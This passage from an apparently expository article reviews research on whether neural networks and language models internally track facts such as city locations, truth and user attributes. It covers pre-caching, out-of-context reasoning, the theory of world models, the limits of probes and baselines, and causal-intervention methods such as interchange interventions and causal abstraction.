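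Researchers can block two of these routes. "Myopic" training removes pre-caching because the loss on a later forecast cannot change how the network computes earlier activations, though the forecast can still use them. Rofin and colleagues removed circuit sharing by giving the network separate weights for the positions before and after a chosen point.

They tried this on two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens are drawn from the most frequent ones so far. In Conditioned Majority, they are drawn from the tokens that most often followed the token A. Tracking the most frequent token, or whether the previous token was A, doesn't help predict the random tokens, because nothing can. The table gives the accuracy on the first token after the random part.

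| | Ordinary training | No circuit sharing | No pre-caching | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority takes one step, since the network only has to count earlier tokens. Conditioned Majority takes two, because one layer has to mark the tokens that follow an A before the next layer can count them. The marks never improve the prediction at their own position, so without pre-caching, training does not reinforce them. In both tasks, probes recovered the useless features least reliably when both routes were blocked, and restoring either route made recovery more reliable.

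On Conditioned Majority, pre-caching clearly produced the feature in the model with separate weights, but Rofin and colleagues found no clear pattern in the ordinary model, which shares weights. They suspect that the ordinary model had learned a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, so its perfect score didn't show that it had learned the expected circuit.

They also trained small models on children's stories written by GPT-4. The model without pre-caching had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model.

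To find out which route had produced a feature, the researchers trained a model, fitted their probes, and then repeated the training run exactly. At each step of the repeat, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the probed value towards its value in the finished model. Grammatical features came much more from direct learning than from pre-caching, which makes sense because a word's part of speech is a strong clue to what can follow it. Pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the middle layers for one other feature, a token's position in the original story. The model had to infer this position from the content because the excerpts started at random points. The same analysis helps explain why a network trained on Othello moves represents some squares of the board better than others.

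Retraining a large model would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from Google's Gemma 2 one at a time and measured the ratio of the effect on later tokens to the effect on the next one. The highest ratio, over 13,000, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code, which seems natural because a program may use a definition long after stating it. But features with high ratios were, if anything, less useful for predicting tokens a few places ahead. Storing information that later positions will need is different from planning what to write there. The ratios describe only the finished model, so they are indirect evidence about what happened in training.

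### A city that no document names

In the experiments so far, the evidence for a hidden fact was mostly in the text the model was reading, whereas the evidence about a city's latitude is scattered across training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such scattered evidence during training. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, about 5,000 per city. Each example gave only the approximate distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away.

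One distance places the coded city somewhere on a circle around the known city. Distances to several known cities narrow it down to a point. No single example includes the coded city's name or enough information to identify it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the models directly which city each code name stood for. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When asked about a typical food, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, the models gave the correct one 57% probability. This question requires a further step, because nothing in the fine-tuning data was about food. A comparison with prompting suggests that the models did not simply recall examples and work out the answer when asked. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the same examples in a prompt and no room to reason in writing.

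The ability was unreliable. The models predicted distances to far-off cities with an average error of 283 km but did worse on cities within 2,000 km, which the training examples had left out. In another task, they learned numerical functions from input-output pairs and could often write down the definitions of simple ones, but they struggled with more complicated ones. When the data mixed two functions and named neither, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. This matters because most facts in ordinary text lack a label, such as a code name, that the model can attach its conclusion to.

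Treutlein and colleagues also ran a version of the coin problem, with each toss in a separate training example. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The probability the models gave to a bias of 0.8 was enough to tell which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4, though the models weren't accurate in absolute terms.

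Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning on tasks of this kind often amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. They got similar results by training such a vector directly and adding it wherever the code name appeared. They hypothesize that the vector pushes the code name towards a concept the model already has, so whatever normally uses that concept also works for the code name. This would explain the answers about food.

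Their evidence on cities is weaker than on other tasks. When they fine-tuned all layers of Gemma 3, the model almost never identified the city. It had some success only when they trained a single middle layer. Unexpectedly, the learned vector pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name. Retraining from another random start gave yet another direction.

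If they are right, Treutlein and colleagues showed how a new name becomes attached to a model's existing concept of Paris, which leaves open how the model came to track the location of Paris in the first place. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closer to answering that because it starts with untrained networks. Park gave 5,075 real cities arbitrary identifiers and trained transformers to answer geometric questions about them, such as how far apart two cities were or whether a city lay inside a region. The networks saw identifiers and answers but never coordinates. For most of the tasks, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network.

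Training on distances arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a surface closer to a map. Networks trained on two or three tasks ended up more alike, even when they had no task in common. In a network trained on all seven, the main directions of variation showed a recognizable world map without a probe. This supports the idea that using the same fact in many different ways pushes a model towards one common representation of it. The locations of places matter in many different ways in ordinary text.

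Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The distances contained enough information to place the cities on the map the network already had, but the network learned to give the right distances without placing the cities there.

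Combining scattered evidence also produces errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, based on experiments on five language models, that a tendency to associate concepts that occur together causes both useful generalization from new facts and some hallucinations. A model that learns that several people live in Paris and speak French may correctly infer that another Parisian speaks French. If those people all play chess, the same process could lead it to conclude that the other Parisian plays chess too.

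*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several other follow-ups that concern behaviour rather than places. In one, a model fine-tuned on insecure code described its own code as insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved as if it lived in that century. Each model learned something that its training examples had in common but that wasn't stated in any of them.

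### What a capable agent must encode

This evidence is about particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general result, though about agents that act rather than models that predict text. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, where each is the probability P that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

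The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions;
- what happens next depends only on the current state and action, by probabilities that stay fixed;
- the agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness;
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

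The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, and for n greater than 1 its error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate from the agent's choices between mutually exclusive goals, without looking inside the agent. For example, we can offer an agent a choice between betting on at most 10 heads in 100 coin tosses and betting on more than 10, then raise the threshold step by step. A competent agent will switch sides at about the number of heads it should expect, and dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of the coin's bias.

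If P is 0.8, n is 101 and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best one, the estimate is off by at most 0.06. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen. Richens and colleagues note that this fits the intuition that an imperfect agent needs to know only the more common transitions.

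The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only a small set of simple goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The world models extracted from these agents were still fairly accurate, and their average error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the assumption of competence at every goal with guarantees for single transitions, since real agents are never equally good at everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to some environments they observe only partly.

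Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A next-token predictor differs from these agents, though it may look just as short-sighted, because it has to output probabilities rather than only choose an action. That is why the posterior could be inferred from the forecast of 0.68.

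The theorem also shows only that the world model can be recovered from what the agent would do under many different goals. It doesn't show that any activation holds the model, or that the agent uses it to plan. A network could meet the theorem's conditions with information about the environment spread through its weights in a form that no probe would find. So the theorem supports the claim that competence requires information about the world, but experiments are needed to find states that carry it.

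### Where the pressure fails

A shortcut is a way to predict the training data well without tracking the fact behind the data. In the two-coin example, a model could forecast the share of heads so far. After heads, heads, tails, this gives 0.67, almost exactly the best forecast. After three heads, it gives 1, while the best forecast is 0.79. If the training data contained few runs of heads, the shortcut and the real solution would have nearly the same loss.

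Next-token training makes some shortcuts easy to find. During training, the model always continues from correct text, even where it would have written something else. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes how, as a result, a model can often predict the next token from nearby tokens without solving the whole task. The shortcut fails on new problems.

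*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths very well. But when the researchers tested how it extrapolated to the forces acting on the planets, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law rather than Newton's. The model may never have needed the force, because a planet's recent positions are a good guide to its next one.

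It's risky to infer from a model's mistakes that it learned only a shortcut. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate one produced legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was tangled, and they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* re-examined this network and found a faithful map in its activations. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The illegal turns came mostly from interference between the features for different intersections, which the network stores in superposition. The test routes were also much harder than the training routes, with start and destination typically 32 moves apart instead of 9.

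Good behaviour is also limited evidence of what a model has learned. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several training methods on Manhattan routes. All the models scored 100% on the next-token test, but the maps reconstructed from their outputs differed. The result about the planets also rests on behaviour, in this case how the model extrapolated. It shows that the model doesn't readily apply Newton's law, but not that its activations contain no information about the forces.

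Training also puts no pressure on a model to track a fact that doesn't affect the data. If the two coins had the same bias and differed only in the year they were minted, no number of tosses would reveal which one was in use. The extension of the world-model theorem to partly visible environments has the same limit. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best way to act doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its actions.

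Training data can also contain only weak evidence of a rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained transformers on chains of operations on binary numbers and held back one pair of operations each time. The networks scored 88–94% on the chains they had seen, whichever pair was missing. On one missing pair they scored 73.2%, but on another only 28.2%. The harder pair began with a shift that drops the last digit, so different inputs can give the same result. Examples involving this operation provide less information about how it works, so more approximations can fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

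A model can track facts despite errors in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position can be better than the move any one of them would reliably choose. The model benefited from this when it picked its most probable moves instead of sampling from all of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this works only if the errors are uncorrelated.

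*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) asks why models often prefer correct answers even when false ones are equally common in the data. The training data included each problem exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a false one. The researchers compared the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of all possible false answers. Comparing it with one false answer at a time would have been misleading, because a model that merely copied the frequencies would give half its probability to the correct answer and split the other half among the errors, so it would seem to favour the truth. The title points to compression as the explanation. Correct answers follow a single rule, which is easier to learn than a list of unrelated mistakes. Errors that follow a consistent rule of their own don't have this disadvantage.

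If the person recording the coin tosses always swapped heads and tails, a model would reach the same low loss but become confident in the wrong conclusion about the coin. Other documents can sometimes reveal that a source is unreliable, but only if the training data includes some that contradict it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on further data that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones.

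## Carrying information: what a probe can and cannot show

Most of the evidence that networks track facts comes from probes, and a successful probe shows that an activation carries information. One variable carries information about another when knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. *Representation in large language models* defines this exactly, as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

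H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise at learning X if you already know Y. With the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the uncertainty about which coin is in use is one bit before the first toss. After that toss, the odds are four to one in favor of one coin, whichever way it lands, and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the first toss carries 0.28 bits of information about the coin.

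Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does. For the same reason, an activation that Llama-2 computes from the name "Oslo" can't carry more information about the city's latitude than the name itself. But the model can put the information into a form that a simple formula can read, and a probe tests whether it has done so.

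### Training and scoring a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe for each layer of the model. The activations at one layer form a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each number in the activation. A second table, Y, holds the true coordinates. A method called ridge regression then finds the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error on the training places. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in those places. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by checking how well the probe predicted training places that they left out of the fit.

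They then applied the finished weights to places the probe had never seen and computed

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 60, 30 and 0, and the probe predicts 54, 33 and 6. The squared errors add up to 81, and the squared distances from the mean latitude of 30 add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 81/1,800, or 0.955. A probe that predicted the mean for every city would score 0, and one with larger total squared error than that would score below 0.

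At 60% of the way through the layers, linear probes scored 0.881, 0.896 and 0.911 on world places for the versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. More flexible, nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.897, 0.916 and 0.926, so a linear formula can read most of what a nonlinear one can.

### Other sources of a high score

A probe can score well because the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again on these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy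 on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the second could have got most of its score by memorizing. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

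Researchers have questioned what the random labels measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked its own probing method last, while another of its tests favored it. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. A probe can memorize a label for each word only if it can identify the word from the activation, which is easier with some activations than others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure that counts the bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels, so a complicated probe counts against the result.

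Memorizing is less of a worry in Gurnee and Tegmark's work on places, because they tested the probe on names it had not been trained on. A probe that memorized random coordinates for the training places would do no better than chance on new ones.

Probes can score well on untrained networks too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. A simple probe on its activations did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive, even though the model's weights were random. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network.

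On some tasks, probes do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to predict a measure of how drug-like each molecule is from the activations of a network that designs molecules. The probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that these probes didn't detect. Random weights scramble the input but preserve most of its information, so a probe can often recover the relevant part.

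The input itself may contain the answer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, with no language model involved. They scored 0.904 on toxic comments, where the score is the chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A high probe score for toxicity is therefore weak evidence about the model. On sentiment, word counts scored 0.83 and probes 0.97, perhaps because counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. Researchers can also choose inputs whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes for the capabilities each query required. The probes got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for classifiers that saw only the text.

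It seems natural to subtract the text-only score from the probe's score, but this can hide what the model adds. Suppose an activation encodes a word's part of speech only where the word alone leaves it open, as with "waltzes". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than one that sees only the word, and the difference would be negative. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and activation together, and take the difference:

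conditional score = score(baseline + activation) − score(baseline)

The conditional score then measures what the activation adds, with no penalty for what it leaves out. In RoBERTa, another language model, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. The conditional score showed that what fades is mostly the information the word alone reveals, while information from context lasts much longer.

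### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional score doesn't show how large the gain could have been. A gain of 0.3 is impressive if the maximum possible gain is 0.35, but less so if it is 0.8. Garg (2026) therefore proposes in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers compare every probe score with both a floor and a ceiling.

The method starts with three choices, which the researcher should make before looking at any probe scores: the target T, such as latitude; the full input I, such as a place name; and a simple description O of that input, such as counts of its letter sequences. The two reference points are

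floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much latitude varies over all the places, and E[Var(T|O)] is how much it still varies, on average, among places with the same description. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could get from the description, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could get from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

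share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For world places, Garg described each name by how often every run of two to four characters occurs in it. The best of several predictors trained on these counts reached an R² of 0.61. That is surprisingly high, but spelling differs between languages, and about a quarter of the names in the dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". With Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.911 for the largest model and a ceiling of 1,

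share = (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77

The probe recovers about 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained. That information must have come from the model's training, because a probe given only letter counts cannot determine where an unfamiliar name like "Oslo" belongs.

The 77% is approximate because Garg could estimate only the floor. Estimating the ceiling would require a predictor that already contains the locations of the places, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value. The probe recovered a larger share if the true ceiling is lower, but a better predictor based on spelling could raise the floor and reduce the share.

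### Places and dates

Garg applied the method to four influential sets of published probes, including those for an Othello board. The table covers all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, with scores for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Names and what the probe predicts | Floor | Score, 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, coordinates | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
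| US places, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places, coordinates | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

The smaller model has the same raw score for historical figures as for songs, films and books, but it recovers 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for the songs, films and books. This may be partly because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the train-test split, so a predictor couldn't learn the spelling of a singer's name from some songs and use it to date the others.

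The geographical claim holds for the world and the United States but fails for New York City. The spelling floor there has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so the larger model's score is indistinguishable from the floor and the smaller model's is below it. A negative share means that a predictor could make better use of the letter counts than a probe could of the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively well on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of cities. Garg's result is also consistent with larger models making better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

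Even the world result depends on the choice of baseline. Barenholtz used a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, built from the words around links to that article. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79, and Llama-2-7B reached about 0.90 on the same places, so the model explains only about half of the variance that this baseline leaves unexplained. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama-2, because each vector is already tied to a specific place, while the model has to work out which place a name like "Paris" refers to.

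Knowing a place's country predicts its coordinates even better. Barenholtz used the average position of the training places in each place's true country as the prediction, which scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both scores are higher than those of any of the language models, so a score of 0.91 doesn't rule out the possibility, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised, that the model encodes only countries.

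Barenholtz then checked how well the probe orders places within a country. The correlation between predicted and true positions was weak for Llama-2-7B, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So the activations contain information about position within a country that the original probe used poorly, presumably because differences between countries account for most of the total error.

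If a model has a real map, a probe should also be able to place regions it was not trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, holding out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, where chance is 50%. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. In New York, with a whole borough held out, the share was 43%, close to chance. Barenholtz held out whole continents, and every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the places in question.

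This is good evidence that Llama-2's activations carry information about location that isn't in the spelling of the name, but much weaker evidence that they contain anything like a system of coordinates. The model could have a coordinate system that is curved or divided into regions, so that a linear probe has to learn the conversion to latitude and longitude region by region. But features for countries and smaller areas would explain most of the same results.

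### Truth and user attributes

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a direction in language models' activations represents whether a statement is true. They trained probes on sets of true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. Garg trained predictors on the letter and word sequences in these statements, and on most of the sets their accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give.

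The exceptions were the sets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where wording alone gave 97–99% accuracy. For instance, if all the numbers are below a hundred, a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is true for almost any number that follows. A probe's high accuracy on such a set is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth.

Testing a probe on a different set from the one it was trained on is more informative, because verbal cues from one set rarely help on another. Garg trained the wording predictor on both sets of number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. It got 49% right, while the published probes, trained and tested the same way, got 97%, which is 94% of the headroom. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations got 96% or 99% on negated translations,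 depending on the model, while the wording predictor got 50%.

Transfer doesn't always work. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the wording predictor got every statement wrong, because a large first number now makes the statement false. The published probes got 7% right with the 13-billion-weight model and 55% with the 70-billion one. The 7% score suggests that the smaller model's probe had picked up something like "the first number is the larger one" instead of truth. Garg doesn't compute a share of headroom here, since a floor far below chance shows only that the verbal cues have reversed. We can't tell from these floors what the successful probes have found, whether truth or something close to it.

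The evidence that chatbots represent their users is the weakest. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes were right 94–98% of the time, and Garg's wording predictors were right 92–98% of the time. On each attribute, the difference between the two was within the margin of error. A second set of probes, which the team used to steer the model's replies, scored slightly below the wording predictors on all four attributes.

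The users in these conversations were role-playing language models instructed to show the attribute in what they wrote. The wording predictors did about as well when they saw only the user's side of the conversation. When Garg trained them on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 76–90%, so some of the cues were specific to GPT-3.5's writing style. These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a representation of its user. Wording alone predicts the attribute too well for these data to settle the question, and a better test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

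### How headroom vanishes

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or the ceiling falls. Garg studied both cases in a task where the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. Small transformers read the results of several studies of the same effect and had to estimate its true size. They also received each study's sampling variance σ², which measures the noise in its result. The true effect varied between studies by a hidden amount τ², which the network could infer only from the spread of the results. A good estimate gives each study the weight 1 / (σ² + τ²). Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight and used the sampling variances as the simple description.

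The floor for a probe's score rises when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If the sampling variance σ² is 0.1, a study's weight is 10 when the hidden variable τ² is 0 and about 1.7 when τ² is 0.5, so a network has to infer τ² to get the weight right. If σ² is 10, the two weights are 0.100 and 0.095. The sampling variance then nearly determines the weight, and a probe could score well on a network that had not inferred τ².

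The ceiling falls when the input doesn't reveal the hidden variable. Garg calls this weak identification. If every result is very noisy, the scatter is about the same whatever τ² is, and no network could recover it. Place names can have this problem too. The United States has 31 Washington counties, as Gurnee and Tegmark mention, so nobody could give the latitude of one from its name alone.

When Garg gave the largest trained network noisier studies, its prediction error rose twelvefold and the probe's score fell:

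| | Original studies | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell because the studies contained less information, mostly because of weak identification. The network's activations captured about the same share of the available information, so the lower score doesn't show that its internal state got worse. Conditional probing would have been misleading here, because the gain over the sampling variances also fell by about half, from 0.58 to 0.31.

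### One state, many facts

A probe that scores above a well-chosen baseline may detect information that the network doesn't use. A failed probe shows even less. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information could still be present in a nonlinear form or elsewhere in the network.

A high score also doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because a state that predicts one fact also predicts whatever correlates with it. A state that encoded only a place's country would predict latitude with an R² of about 0.96, and would also predict its currency and official language. One researcher could report a representation of latitude and another a representation of currency, and both would be right that the state carries that information.

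Mutual information is also symmetric. A city's latitude carries exactly as much information about Llama-2's activation as the activation carries about the latitude, but nobody would say that the latitude is about the activation. *Representation in large language models* acknowledges this symmetry and relies on further conditions to break it. Its example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because people use it to find their way.

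Better test cases can rule out some of the candidates. Barenholtz recommends places whose location differs from what their names would suggest. Paris, Texas, has a French-sounding name but lies much farther south than France, so a probe could show whether an activation follows the name or the latitude. But some facts always vary together. The latitude of a place determines how long its days are in June, so no selection of places on Earth could show that an activation carries information about one and not the other.

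## Being used: what interventions add

A network can hold information that has no effect on what it does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a tiny example. Their network takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and outputs the sum. It has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights them as follows:

output = 0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k

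For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the i + j unit correctly reads 5, and it is right for every other input too. But if someone sets that unit to 50, the output is still 9, because the unit's weight is zero. The network adds all three numbers in one step, but a researcher who relied on probes would find i + j in one unit and k in another, and might conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

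Jerry Fodor held that a genuine representation must have causal powers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this condition to language models. The i+j unit lacks such powers, however accurately a probe reads it, so it fails both Fodor's condition and Harding's second criterion, use.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Imagine another network that does add in two steps. One unit holds S = i + j, another holds k, and the output is S + k. For (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and the output is again 9. There are three common ways to intervene on the S unit.

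Ablation removes what the unit contributes. Setting S to 0 lowers the output from 9 to 4, so the output depends on this unit. But any unit that contributed 5 would cause the same drop, so ablation reveals little about what the unit holds. In a real network, zero may be an unusual value, so researchers sometimes substitute an average or the unit's value on another input.

Steering pushes the state in a chosen direction. Adding 10 to S raises the output to 19. In a language model, researchers often get the direction by comparing average activations:

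new activation = old activation + α × (average for women − average for men)

If pushing the model's activations along the direction makes it continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she" instead of "he", the direction affects the choice of pronoun. The number α sets the strength of the push. Researchers have similarly edited the representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves.

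An interchange intervention replaces the state with one from a different input. To do this on the S unit, a researcher would:

1. run the network on (1, 1, 7) and record S, which is 2;
2. run it on (2, 3, 4), but replace the 5 in the S unit with the 2;
3. let the rest of the computation continue, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.

This swap is a stricter test because the hypothesis that the unit holds i + j predicts the exact output, 1 + 1 + 4. The experiment that inserted activations from a prompt about Bill Gates into a prompt about Angela Merkel used the same kind of swap.

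In a language model, researchers can swap a single feature by replacing only the part of the activation that lies along its direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and v·h is the weighted sum that reads an activation h along v, then

new h = h(Nairobi) + (v·h(Oslo) − v·h(Nairobi)) × v

With v as the latitude direction, the new activation has Oslo's value for latitude and keeps everything else from Nairobi.

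### Causal abstraction

Researchers can use such swaps to test a whole algorithm, under a theory called causal abstraction. They write down an algorithm that the network might be following, including its intermediate variables, and match each variable to a part of the network. The match is correct if swapping a part always changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the algorithm's output.

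On the input (1, 2, 3), the two-step algorithm returns 6. If S is changed to 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), and k stays at 3, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. The two-step network also gives 12 after the matching swap, so it passes. The i+j+k network fails because swapping its i+j unit leaves the output at 6. However, the i+j+k network does match a simpler algorithm that computes the total at once. Swapping its total unit gives 15, the sum of 4, 5 and 6.

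A full test covers every pair of inputs and every variable. With three single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Real networks rarely match the algorithm on all pairs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the two agree. Researchers also often don't know where the network stores a variable. To find it, a method called distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of its activations so that swapping a few of the rotated numbers changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

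Geiger and colleagues compared swaps with probes in a version of BERT they had fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether the first contradicts the second. The correct answer depends partly on the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "bread" and "stale bread". Probes found information about that relation at nearly every location the researchers examined, but swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few, with the best match in the fourth layer. The model therefore either didn't use most of the information the probes found or used it in some other way. Even at the best location, the algorithm fitted only some of the 1,000 test sentences.

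### Content from a causal role

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a match of this kind can give an internal state its content. Their example is a puzzle from animal and child psychology. A child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is yes if both pairs contain identical items or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm for this has one variable for whether the shapes are the same, another for whether the faces are the same, and a step that compares the two.

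The variable for the faces meets all three of Harding's criteria. It carries information about whether the expressions match, and the final step uses that information. It can also misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling and someone sets the variable to "different", both its value and the answer are wrong. If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of a neural network, the part of the network that corresponds to this variable plays the same role and, on this view, has the same content.

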